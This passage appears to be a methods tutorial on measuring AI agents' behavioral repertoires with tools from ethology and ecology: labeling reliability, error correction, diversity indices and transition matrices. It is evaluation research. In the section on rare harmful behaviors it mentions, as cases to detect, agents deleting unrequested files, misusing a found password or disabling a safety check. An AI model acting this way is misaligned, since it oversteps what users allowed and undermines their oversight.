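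The next step is to limit the answers the labeler can give. Zhao and colleagues constrain the output so that every label belongs to the ethogram. Cloos and colleagues require the model to use exact names from a fixed list, leave no gaps or overlaps between activities, and check all these rules before it finishes. Gao and colleagues let their labeler propose new categories when nothing fits, which helps while a list is still growing. In a comparison of prompts, however, the list has to stay fixed, because otherwise a category could exist for one prompt's runs and not for the other's.

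Gao and colleagues also give the model a library of ambiguous quotes, along with the labels people settled on and the rules they used. This is equivalent to training a new observer on difficult cases.

An ordinary program can check part of the labeling if each label must include a verbatim quote. Zhao and colleagues accept a quote only if it appears word for word in the step. This prevents a model from supporting a label with something the agent never wrote, though the model can still misread a real quote. The quotes also let a person review a label in seconds without reading the whole trajectory.

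The labeler should not know which prompt a run came from, since its expectations could bias the labels. When Cloos and colleagues scored play across three models, they removed the models' names from the transcripts and presented the runs in random order as subjects a, b and c. Hiding a system prompt or persona is harder, because the researcher has to delete the prompt, any persona file, and every passage in which the agent quotes them. The agent's style may still reveal the condition. In the island runs, for example, the persona file permitted swearing, and one agent swore when a thrown rock produced a new block. To check for such clues, the researcher can have a separate model predict the condition from the cleaned transcript. If its predictions are accurate, the researcher can label a version containing only actions and results, and see whether the difference between prompts remains.

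The last task is to compare the model's labels with those of people working independently, using steps sampled at random from every condition. Comparing two models' labels takes less effort but can't replace this, because the models may make the same mistakes. Cloos and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label the timelines of agents running on the same model, so the labeler may have been especially likely to accept the agents' own descriptions of what they were doing.

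### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers who both call most steps "reading" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the labelers agree and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

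Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 steps involve testing.

| | Model: testing | Model: not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Person: testing | 15 | 15 |
| Person: not testing | 5 | 65 |

The person and the model agree on 80 of the 100 steps, so pₒ = 0.80. The person labels 30 percent of steps as testing and the model 20 percent, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 of the steps. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

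Researchers have reported several such figures for Act-ONOMY, the shared vocabulary of agent actions. All but the last row come from Gao and colleagues.

| Labelers | Material | Action | Sub-action | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, before clarifying the definitions | 15 sentences from papers | 0.53 | 0.48 | – |
| The same two people, afterwards | 20 new sentences | 0.87 | 0.72 | – |
| One model and one person | Sentences from papers | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
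| Three models, each against a person | 36 quotes | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Two people | 90 quotes from trajectories | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Three models with one another | 523 quotes from trajectories | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| One model and one person (Zhao and colleagues) | 56 steps from trajectories | 0.30 | – | – |

The model labeler reached 0.74 on sentences from papers, while Zhao and colleagues' labeler reached only 0.30 on real trajectories with the same ten actions. One likely reason is that a sentence in a paper describes a behavior in a researcher's words, often close to the name of the category, whereas a step in a trajectory may mix a half-finished thought with a shell command. Gao and colleagues also built the categories from sentences in papers.

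The tasks also differed. Labelers who are given a sentence or a quote only have to classify it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the person and the model each had to find the behaviors too, and they marked 131 and 140 passages respectively. A passage that only one of them noticed counts as a disagreement. The table's 523 quotes include only those that all three models picked out, so that comparison leaves out anything one of them missed. When Gao and colleagues had people label quotes from trajectories, agreement on actions was still 0.81, which suggests that finding the behaviors causes much of the disagreement. The labeling models were different as well. Zhao and colleagues' kappa also pools 560 yes-or-no decisions, ten for each step, so the two figures aren't on quite the same scale.

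Agreement varied widely between categories, which the pooled figure doesn't show. The person labeled memory actions in 13 of the 56 steps and the model labeled none. They agreed on the other 43 steps, or 77 percent, but kappa was 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance when one labeler never uses the label. For evaluating, kappa was −0.16. The model labeled planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. This gap is worrying because planning is central to the traits that Zhao and colleagues derive from these labels.

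All of this rests on very little human labeling. With 20 sentences, one changed answer moves kappa by about 0.06. The 56 steps come from only eight trajectories and make up about one in 17,000 of the steps that the model labeled. Only one person labeled them, so nobody can tell whether disagreements come from the model or the definitions. For sub-actions, the definitions seem at least partly at fault, since two people agreed at only 0.44 on quotes from trajectories. The three models agreed with one another at 0.71 on a different set of quotes, but Altmann warned that "greater agreement does not guarantee more information." The models may be applying the definitions more consistently than people do, or they may share habits that people don't.

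### How errors affect shares and order

A time budget can still be reliable when agreement on single labels is poor, because many errors cancel out. When Gao and colleagues had three models label 25 trajectories from each of three agents, the models ranked the actions by frequency in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99.

Labeling errors that are equally common under both prompts usually make a difference in shares look smaller. Suppose a labeler catches 80 percent of testing steps and wrongly labels 10 percent of other steps as testing. True shares of 30 and 20 percent then appear as 31 and 24 percent. Error rates that depend on the prompt are worse, because they can lead the researcher to report an effect on behavior that the prompt didn't have. If the second prompt makes the agent talk about testing more often, and the labeler therefore wrongly labels 20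 percent of other steps as testing, a true share of 20 percent under both prompts appears as 24 percent under the first and 32 percent under the second.

Measures of order are much more sensitive to labeling errors. Consider an agent that alternates between two equally common behaviors, reading and editing, with a 5 percent chance of switching at each step. Its bouts last 20 steps on average. Now suppose that a labeler mislabels 10 percent of steps at random.

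The shares don't change, because as many reading steps become editing as the reverse. But two neighboring labels now differ in two situations: when the agent really switched and the labeler got both steps right or both wrong, and when the agent didn't switch and the labeler got exactly one step wrong. The chance of exactly one error in two steps is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Apparent switching is therefore

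0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.212.

The agent appears to switch behaviors on 21 percent of steps instead of 5, and its mean bout appears to last 4.7 steps instead of 20. This happens because each wrong label in the middle of a bout adds two false switches and cuts the bout into three pieces.

Such errors can also hide a real effect. If a second prompt makes the agent switch on 10 percent of steps, its true bouts are half as long as under the first. With the same labeler, which is right 90 percent of the time, apparent switching is 24 percent and the mean bout is 4.1 steps, so the twofold difference in bout length shrinks to about 15 percent. Each behavior's share of steps is the same under both prompts, so the prompts differ only in the order of behaviors.

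The shares held steady here only because the two behaviors were equally common. A behavior that takes up 2 percent of steps would appear to take up almost 12 percent with the same labeler.

### Correcting for errors

A confusion matrix gives, for each true behavior, the probability that the labeler assigns each label. Researchers estimate it from steps that people have also labeled, treating the people's labels as correct. If p is the list of true shares, q the list of measured shares and C the confusion matrix, then q = pC, and so p = qC⁻¹. In the testing example, subtracting the 10 percent false-alarm rate from the measured 31 percent and dividing by 0.8 − 0.1 gives the true share, 30 percent. Researchers should estimate a separate matrix for each prompt, since the error rates may differ.

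The same approach works for order if errors at neighboring steps are independent. Let F be the table of true frequencies of each pair of consecutive behaviors and G the measured one. Then G = CᵀFC, and inverting C on both sides recovers F. For the agent that reads and edits, this reduces to

s = (s′ − c) / (1 − 2c),

where s is the true rate of switching, s′ the apparent rate, and c the chance of exactly one error in two steps. With s′ = 0.212 and c = 0.18, s is 0.05, as it should be.

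The correction is very sensitive to the error rate. If the researcher assumes a labeler error rate of 8 percent instead of 10, the estimated mean bout is 11 steps. At 12 percent, it is more than 700. With 56 checked steps, the standard error of a 10 percent error rate is 4 percentage points, so the corrected figure would be meaningless. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires checking about 900 steps, and more if errors cluster within runs.

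Labeling errors may well cluster, because similar steps tend to get the same wrong label. Clustered errors create fewer false switches than random ones, so the formula corrects too much. This is a good reason for people to check continuous stretches as well as scattered steps.

A hidden Markov model uses the whole sequence of labels. It treats the true behavior as a hidden state that changes according to a transition matrix, and each label as an imperfect sign of that state. If one "edit" label appears in the middle of a long bout of reading, the agent may have switched to editing and back, or the labeler may have made a mistake. With the probabilities above, a mistake is (0.95² × 0.1) / (0.05² × 0.9), or about 40, times as likely as a real switch. For two "edit" labels in a row, mistakes are still about 4.5 times as likely. For three, a real bout of editing is about twice as likely as three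 mistakes.

Counting switches in the cleaned sequence would give too low a number, because the cleaning removes real short bouts along with false ones. It's better to estimate the transition probabilities directly from the noisy labels, with the error rates fixed at the values from human checks. The model also assumes that each behavior has a constant chance of continuing. If an agent sometimes tests in single steps and sometimes in long bouts, the model will tend to treat the single tests as labeling errors.

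The best protection is to avoid guessing when the log already records what the agent did. A program can identify from a tool call whether the agent opened a file, changed it or ran the tests, and it gives the same call the same label every time. Badertdinov and Golubev, and Ma and colleagues, label coding agents largely this way. Rule-based labeling also produces errors, but they are systematic. If a rule doesn't cover an unusual test command, the program misses that command in every run. Such errors usually distort bouts less than random ones, but they can bias a comparison if the agent uses the command more often under one prompt. This is another reason to check what ends up in "other" under each prompt.

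Logs can't show whether an agent was planning or had recognized the limits of its knowledge, so a model or a person still has to label those. It makes sense to take the order of actions from the log and separately label what the agent wrote. On the island, a program could also search the log of commands and positions for the mid-jump throws that are too brief for the timelines.

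## Measuring the size and variety of a repertoire

After labeling the runs, a researcher can count the behaviors an agent showed, but the count describes only a sample. An agent that shows 18 behaviors in a week of runs may be capable of more. Ecologists face the same problem when they count the species in a forest, and they developed most of the methods in this section.

### Accumulation curves and equal effort

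A behavior accumulation curve plots the number of different behaviors seen so far against the amount of observation. It climbs steeply while the common behaviors appear and flattens as new ones become scarce. If it is still climbing at the end of the data, the researcher has not watched long enough.

Hugo, Cristaldo and DeSouza (2020), in *Nonaggressive behavior*, used such a curve to check an ethogram of nine behaviors for two termite species, one of which lives as a lodger in the other's nests. They concluded that 250 independent observations would capture all nine behaviors, and they made 1,240. But these were far from independent, because they came from only 40 termites, each observed 31 times at ten-second intervals. The curve also couldn't reveal a behavior missing from the list, because it counted only the nine already on it. When hosts threatened lodger workers, the workers dropped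 fecal pellets in front of the attackers' heads and escaped. The researchers saw this 33 times, but the curve flattened without it because it was not on their list.

The shape of a curve depends on the order in which the behaviors happened to appear. Rarefaction removes this dependence by averaging over all possible subsamples. If a record has n events and S behaviors, and behavior i occurs nᵢ times, the expected number of behaviors in a random subsample of m events is

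E[Sₘ] = S − Σ C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each fraction is the probability that the subsample misses behavior i. For the mouse that Casarrubea and colleagues filmed, 76 of the 304 events would contain 6.2 of the eight behaviors on average, and 152 would contain 7.4.

Rarefaction matters when one prompt produces more data than another. If an agent completes 400 bouts under one prompt and 150 under the other, the researcher should reduce the first sample to 150 before comparing repertoire sizes. Otherwise the prompt with more bouts will seem to give the agent a larger repertoire. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models that solve math problems, comparing the number of distinct strategies at matched numbers of correct solutions. It leaves out wrong solutions because there are far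 more ways to be wrong than right, so a model that makes varied mistakes can look inventive. For the same reason, it's worth measuring the variety of an agent's successful and failed runs separately.

### How much remains unseen

Suppose a researcher has 400 bouts from an agent, and they include 18 different behaviors. The number of behaviors seen once, f₁, is 4, and the number seen twice, f₂, is 2.

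The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future bouts that will show a new behavior is f₁/n, here 4/400, or 1 percent. Coverage, the share of future bouts that will show a behavior already seen, is therefore about 99 percent. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula intuitively. Hiding one bout and checking whether its behavior occurs in the other 399 tests how well a sample predicts a fresh observation. When this is repeated for all 400 bouts, the test fails only for the four whose behaviors occurred once. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples of independent observations, even if the number of possible kinds is infinite.

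The Chao1 estimate concerns the number of unseen behaviors, f₀:

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4.

The agent's repertoire would then have about 22 behaviors. The derivation of the formula assumes that behavior i occurs λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size and that its count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of missing it is e^(−λᵢ), of seeing it once λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and of seeing it twice λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Summing each probability over all behaviors gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that E[f₁]² ≤ 2E[f₀]E[f₂]. Chao1 therefore estimates the smallest number of unseen behaviors consistent with the data, and the true number could be much larger.

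Coverage can be 99 percent even when about four of 22 behaviors are missing, because the four together account for only about 1 percent of bouts. Each occurs on average once in 400 bouts.

The estimated number of unseen behaviors is much less reliable than their estimated share. If one of the four behaviors seen once had occurred a second time, the Chao1 estimate would have fallen from 4 to 1.5, while coverage would have changed by a quarter of a percentage point. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call this sensitivity "fragility". In their example, a language model answers one question 15 times, giving answers with six different meanings, of which three occur once and two occur twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of unseen meanings is 0.20, and the Chao1 estimate of their number is 2.25. In the researchers' model of the example, the true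 share is 0.21, close to the Good–Turing estimate, but it is divided among 21 unseen meanings, about nine times the Chao1 estimate.

Labeling errors are a particular problem here because both formulas depend on the rarest labels. A labeler who gets 1 percent of 400 bouts wrong makes four errors, and each could add a behavior to the repertoire that the agent never showed. People should check every behavior recorded only once or twice, which takes a few minutes.

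### When the rare behavior is the harmful one

Coverage weights behaviors by how often they occur, regardless of how much they matter. A figure of 99 percent offers little reassurance if one of the agent's four unseen behaviors is deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. At that coverage, about four of the next 400 bouts would show an unseen behavior, and about 4,000 of the next 400,000 would.

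If a particular behavior has never occurred in n independent bouts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because a behavior with that rate would be absent from all n bouts only about 5 percent of the time. For 400 bouts, the upper limit is about one in 133. Getting it below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 bouts without the behavior.

All these estimates depend on future runs resembling past ones. An agent that would misuse a password if it found one can't do so in runs that contain no password, and no calculation from those runs will reveal the risk. A researcher worried about a harmful behavior should set up situations that make it likely and search the logs for it. This won't give a fair estimate of how often the behavior occurs, but it can show that the behavior is part of the repertoire.

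### Bouts that depend on one another

Successive bouts are rarely independent, and dependence usually makes a sample look more complete than it is. Pananjady and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme case. An agent repeats its last behavior 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one at random from 10,000 equally common behaviors. In 1,000 steps it shows only about ten, so behaviors not yet seen will make up more than 99 percent of what it does in the long run. Yet the Good–Turing estimate of this unseen share is at most 1 percent on average, because it counts only steps whose behavior appears once in the sample, and such a step must differ from the one before it, which happens at most 1 percent of the time.

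Counting bouts instead of steps removes immediate repeats, since neighboring bouts always show different behaviors, but it doesn't remove longer repeating patterns. An agent building a tower may switch between fetching and stacking dozens of times, so neither behavior counts as rare, even if the agent never builds another tower.

Pananjady and colleagues propose hiding each observation together with its neighbors, then looking for its behavior in the rest of the record. The hidden window has to be longer than the time over which earlier behavior influences later behavior. For agents, a natural choice is to hide the whole run containing the observation.

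Suppose the 400 bouts come from ten runs. Besides the four behaviors seen once, two others occurred 15 times each, but each in only one run, so 34 of the 400 bouts show a behavior that no other run contains. The estimated coverage of a new run is then 91.5 percent, not 99. Researchers can also apply Chao1's formula to runs, which ecologists call Chao2. If six behaviors occurred in only one run and two in exactly two runs, the formula gives 6²/(2 × 2), or nine unseen behaviors instead of four.

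Independent runs don't help if the behaviors are defined too finely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had four models attack the same vulnerable system 100 times each and compared the sequence of phases in each attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, produced 98 different sequences in 100 runs. At least 96 of them must have occurred only once, so if each whole sequence counts as a behavior, coverage is no more than 4 percent. The entropy of whole sequences, which *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* recommends, has the same problem. It would be 6.6 bits for this model, but 100 runs can't produce more than 6.64 bits, so it mainly reflects the number of runs.

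### Hill numbers and evenness

Knowing how many behaviors an agent has says little about its variety if it spends nearly all its time on one. Hill numbers include the shares pᵢ as well:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The order q controls how much weight common behaviors get. At order 0 every behavior counts equally, so D₀ is the number of behaviors. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit as q approaches 1 is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2, D₂ is 1/Σ pᵢ². Since Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two randomly chosen steps show the same behavior, D₂ is large when such matches are rare.

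For an agent with shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the three numbers are:

- D₀ = 4
- D₁ = exp(0.940) = 2.56
- D₂ = 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.92

All three Hill numbers are expressed as a number of equally common behaviors. The mouse's are 8, 3.5 and 2.8. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) distinguishes such numbers from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits or nats. The difference matters when comparing agents. An agent with 16 equally common behaviors has Hill numbers twice as large as those of an agent with eight, but its entropy is 4 bits compared with 3.

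D₀ depends heavily on rare behaviors and therefore on how long the researcher has watched. D₂ hardly changes when a rare behavior turns up, so a modest sample is enough to estimate it well, but D₂ is useless for detecting rare harm. It makes sense to report D₀, D₁ and D₂.

Evenness measures how equally an agent divides its activity among its behaviors, and the simplest version is D₁/D₀. It is 1 when all shares are equal and 0.64 in the example. Because it includes D₀, it falls as the sample grows and additional rare behaviors appear, even if the agent hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore compare it at equal sampling effort too.

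### Behaviors that resemble one another

Hill numbers treat running one test and running all tests as being as different as running a test and deleting a database. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) counts this indifference to similarity among their main shortcomings. Leinster and Cobbold offered a remedy in *Measuring diversity* (2012). They give every pair of kinds a similarity Zᵢⱼ from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and calculate how ordinary each kind is:

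(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

This is the average similarity between kind i and a randomly chosen observation. The diversity of order q is then

(Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)),

again with a limit at order 1. If no two kinds have anything in common, this reduces to the ordinary Hill number.

If an agent divides its steps equally among running selected tests, running all tests, reading source files and reading test files, its ordinary diversity is 4 at every order. With a similarity of 0.8 between the two kinds of testing and between the two kinds of reading, each behavior's ordinariness is 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45, and diversity falls to 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If the similarity within each pair were 1, diversity would be exactly 2, as if the researcher had merged each pair into one category.

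The researcher has to choose the similarities, and there's no correct value for the similarity between two kinds of test. An ordinary ethogram also involves such choices, because merging two behaviors sets their similarity to 1 and separating them sets it to 0. An intermediate value is often more reasonable than either. As with merging categories, the researcher should fix the values before comparing prompts and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible ones.

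### Diversity within and between prompts

So far each diversity figure has described one set of data. With two prompts, a researcher can also ask how much of the total variety exists under each prompt and how much comes from the difference between them. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, requires the two parts to multiply to the diversity of the pooled data:

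pooled diversity = within-condition diversity × between-condition diversity.

Ecologists call the three quantities gamma, alpha and beta. Beta, the between-condition part, is the equivalent number of completely distinct conditions. For two equally weighted prompts, it ranges from 1, when the agent behaves identically under both, to 2, when no behavior occurs under both.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains why the within-condition and between-condition parts of variety have to be independent. If the variety within conditions limited the possible difference between them, we couldn't compare that difference across agents with different amounts of within-condition variety. Some common indices lack this independence. Suppose an agent shows ten equally common behaviors under one prompt and ten entirely different ones under another. The index 1 − Σpᵢ² is 0.90 under each prompt and 0.95 for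 the pooled data, a difference of only 0.05. With Hill numbers, the between-condition part is 20/10 = 2, which correctly indicates two completely distinct sets of behaviors.

At order 1, this part turns out to be the Jensen–Shannon divergence in another form. Let p and q again be the distributions under the two prompts, m their average and H the entropy in nats. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

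Splitting each logarithm into two gives

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + ½ Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ ½(pᵢ + qᵢ) ln mᵢ.

The first two terms are −½H(p) and −½H(q). In the last term, ½(pᵢ + qᵢ) is mᵢ, so that term is H(m). Therefore

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)],

and taking exponentials,

exp(JS) = exp(H(m)) / exp(½[H(p) + H(q)]).

The numerator is the pooled diversity at order 1, and the denominator is the within-condition diversity, which equals the geometric mean of the diversities under the two prompts. Their ratio is the between-condition diversity. At this order, the ethological measure and the divergence are the same quantity on different scales, so calculating both adds no information. If the divergence is in bits, the base is 2 instead of e. Both measures have the same bias, which exaggerates the difference between prompts in small samples.

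The within-condition part and the other orders add information that the divergence alone does not capture. The two changes described earlier had the same divergence of about 0.37 bits, but one agent switched from mostly reading to mostly editing, while the other went from using four behaviors equally to spending 92 percent of its steps reading.

| | Reading gives way to editing | Equal use gives way to reading |
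|---|---|---|
| Diversity under the first prompt, order 1 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Diversity under the second prompt, order 1 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| Within-condition diversity, order 1 | 2.56 | 2.40 |
| Pooled diversity, order 1 | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| Between-condition diversity, order 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between-condition diversity, order 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Between-condition diversity, order 2 | 1.53 | 1.37 |

In the first column, the agent's diversity is the same under both prompts at every order, because swapping the names of two behaviors doesn't change a Hill number. But the agent's behavior differs greatly between them, so a researcher who compared only diversity scores would conclude that the prompt had no effect.

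The agent's behavior became much narrower in the second column, but the within-condition figure of 2.40 is close to the 2.56 in the first because it averages a high value with a low one. The two prompts' diversities therefore need to be reported separately. Order 2 also distinguishes the two cases, while order 1 does not, because order 2 gives more weight to the most common behaviors.

Order 0 is most useful for rare behaviors. For example, a second prompt might leave the shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) almost unchanged but lead the agent to spend 1 percent of its steps on a fifth behavior, such as disabling a safety check. The divergence is 0.005 bits, and the between-condition diversity at order 1 is 1.003. At order 0 it is 5/4.5, or 1.11, because the pooled data contain five behaviors and the two prompts average 4.5. However, order 0 gives the same figure if the fifth behavior appeared only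 once by chance. Weighting the prompts equally is also safest at orders other than 1, because *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* reports that only order 1 satisfies every requirement for a diversity measure and also splits into independent parts.

Real agents also vary in these two ways separately. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had Chinese models generate game strategies with different attitudes, including cooperative and aggressive, with 25 strategies per attitude. It then grouped the strategies by cooperation rate, using ten equal bins. With a prompt called Refine, GLM-5.1 had the highest average entropy within attitudes, 1.69 nats, equivalent to 5.4 equally common bins. It also had the smallest gap between attitudes, with its cooperative strategies cooperating only 28 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones. With the default prompt, Qwen3-Max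 had an entropy of zero because all 25 strategies with a given attitude cooperated equally often. Strategies can therefore vary widely even when an instruction to be aggressive has a limited effect on how often they cooperate.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found little variety in the behavior of two models in a simulated race to develop AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano mostly chose safe actions, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite mostly chose unsafe ones. The study grouped similar trajectories into eleven types. People's trajectories covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories fit no type. A diversity score for that model would depend mostly on whether the researcher treated those trajectories as one further type, many types, or missing data.

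### The island's accumulation curves

Cloos and colleagues plotted accumulation curves for their island agents, showing the average number of different activity labels that an agent had received by each point in its run. They compared six conditions:

| Agents | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without the persona file, with a shorter system prompt | 5 | 30 |
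| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 |

The six conditions differ in length, so the fair point to compare them is hour ten. Even at that point, the agents have not done equal numbers of activities, because the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on files. A curve plotted against hours shows how much variety an agent produces in a day, while one plotted against the number of activities would show how varied the agent is when it is active. An agent could do poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

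The researchers also had a model list the activities recorded in each agent's memory files. Removing the persona and shortening the prompt made no clear difference to the range of activities. The Kimi and GPT-5.5 agents had a much narrower range. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents' memory files grew more slowly, which may explain some of this gap, since an agent that writes less will seem to have done less.

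The result for the persona also warrants caution. A range of activities is a measure of order 0, so agents with and without a persona could have the same range but divide their time very differently. Five runs can also miss fairly common activities. Four of the 13 main Opus agents built a tower of at least ten blocks, but a random sample of five of the 13 would include none of those four about 10 percent of the time.

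As Cloos and colleagues point out, their fixed list of 25 activity labels limits the diversity that the curves can show. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 looked up which figures it had already made and chose a new one, such as a heart, an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Most of these figures would count as "drawing", so the agent's curve could stay flat even though it made something new each session. A flat curve on the island may therefore mean that an agent has stopped doing new things, or that the labels are too broad to distinguish them. To find out which, researchers could divide "drawing" by subject in every condition and plot the curves again.

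### Why diversity is not complexity

Even with a perfect list of behaviors, high diversity does not necessarily mean rich or flexible behavior. Animal welfare researchers face this problem because they want to use behavioral variety as a sign that an animal is coping well. Raudies and Gygax (2024), in *The construction of a measure of behavioural complexity*, explain why the Shannon index is not enough. The index is highest when an animal divides its time equally among all its behaviors, but healthy animals sleep much more than they play. It can also rise when an animal develops a stereotypy, a repetitive movement such as pacing that often indicates poor welfare.

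The same can happen with an agent. Suppose an agent spends 50 percent of its steps reading, 30 percent editing and 20 percent testing, which gives a diversity of 2.8 at order 1. It then gets stuck and spends a fifth of its steps repeating a command that fails, dividing the rest among the other three activities in the same proportions as before. Its diversity rises to 3.8.

The index also ignores order. An agent that picks each step at random from ten behaviors has maximum diversity, but its behavior has no organization. Raudies and Gygax adopt a view of complexity in which both rigid routines and random behavior are simple, and complex behavior lies in between.

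One study tried to build a better score from 14 features of a behavioral sequence, including the number of behaviors, the Shannon index and how much behaviors vary in duration. It simulated sequences with 5 to 20 behaviors and about 1,000 changes of behavior in 24 hours, a rate taken from videos of pigs. A principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of features that account for most of the variation, produced two components. The first, "general complexity", explained 60 percent of the variance, and the second, "state variability", explained 28 percent. Both increased with the number of behaviors and decreased with the proportion of short ones.

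The researchers had hoped to condense complexity into a compact measure. They reduced 14 features to two components, but a single number would have lost more than a quarter of the variance. The components also changed somewhat when they applied the method to three sets of real data, despite clear similarities. A complexity score from one collection of agent runs may therefore combine its features differently from a score with the same name from another.

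## Measuring the order of behaviors

Researchers measure the order of an agent's behaviors by counting how often each behavior follows each of the others. The agent's time budget and Hill numbers don't reflect this order, since they would stay the same if its steps were shuffled at random.

### Building a transition matrix

The coding agent that repaired a date function took ten steps under its first prompt. With the coarse labels, they were explore (four times), edit, test, explore, edit, test and test. Ten steps contain nine transitions:

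| Current step | Next: explore | Next: edit | Next: test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Edit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition matrix. After exploring, the agent explored again with probability 0.6 and edited with probability 0.4. After editing, it always ran a test. The agent tested three times, but no step followed the last test, so that row's total is 2.

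When a researcher adds up counts from several runs, the last step of one run must not count as leading to the first step of the next. Adding "start" and "end" as extra categories avoids this and also records how runs begin and what agents do just before they stop.

Four of the nine transitions are repeats, in which a behavior follows itself. Their number depends heavily on how the harness divides the work. If the agent had combined its first four steps into one command, three of the four repeats would disappear. Without repeats, the sequence is explore, edit, test, explore, edit, test, and every nonempty row has a single probability of 1. The agent's strict cycle is obvious, but the matrix no longer shows how long it explored. A study of aging in fruit flies, *Measuring the repertoire of age-related behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster*, measures time in transitions to separate how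 long a fly stays in one behavior from the order in which it moves between behaviors. Anyone who drops repeats should report bout lengths separately.

Dropping repeats also creates structural zeros, cells that are always empty under the counting rules, and this changes the counts expected by chance in the other cells. Suppose reading makes up 40 percent of an agent's bouts, and editing and testing 30 percent each. If order were random and repeats were allowed, reading would follow 40 percent of tests. Without repeats, it would follow about 67 percent, because every reading bout must come after an edit or a test. An agent that reads after 60 percent of its tests therefore does so slightly less often than expected by chance, although the usual calculation would suggest a strong preference.

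In *Temporal microstructure of dyadic social behavior during relationship formation in mice*, Lee, Fu and colleagues (2019) calculate these expected counts by iterative proportional fitting. The procedure starts with a table that has zeros on the diagonal and equal numbers elsewhere. It scales each row to its observed total, then each column, and repeats until both sets of totals match.

### How much data a matrix needs

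Casarrubea and colleagues give three requirements. The number of transitions should be at least five times the number of behaviors, no more than 20 percent of cells should be empty, and there should be at least three times as many subjects as behaviors. For the 10 actions and 46 sub-actions of Act-ONOMY, this means:

| | 10 behaviors | 46 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the matrix | 100 | 2,116 |
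| Minimum transitions | 50 | 230 |
| Maximum empty cells | 20 | 423 |
| Minimum subjects | 30 | 138 |

The first requirement is much weaker than the second. Fifty transitions can fill at most half of the 100 cells for 10 actions, and 230 can fill at most 11 percent of the 2,116 cells for 46 behaviors. To meet the second requirement with 46 behaviors, an agent would have to make at least 1,693 different transitions. An agent with regular habits might never do that, however long it ran, so the 10 actions are the realistic choice for most studies of order.

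A run is the closest equivalent of a subject. Under the third requirement, the 25 activity labels on the island would need 75 runs, but Cloos and colleagues had 13 in their main condition.

Some rows can also have few observations even when the total is large. If an agent plans only 20 times and half of those steps lead to executing, the standard error of that probability is 0.11. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents a method for modeling the records of language-model agents, adds 1 to every count before normalizing so that unobserved transitions don't get a probability of zero. This is harmless in a row with 100 observed transitions and 10 possible next steps. In a row with 20 observed transitions and 46 possible next steps, 46 of the 66 counts would be artificial, which would make all such rows look much alike.

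### Common and surprising transitions

The behavior that most frequently follows another is often just the most common behavior overall. Suppose a record contains 1,000 transitions, of which 700 lead to executing, 200 to evaluating and 100 to planning. Planning is the current step in 100 of them. If the current step made no difference, about 70 of those 100 would lead to executing, 20 to evaluating and 10 to planning.

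An adjusted residual compares the observed count O with this expectation:

E = (row total × column total) / N

residual = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − row total/N) × (1 − column total/N)],

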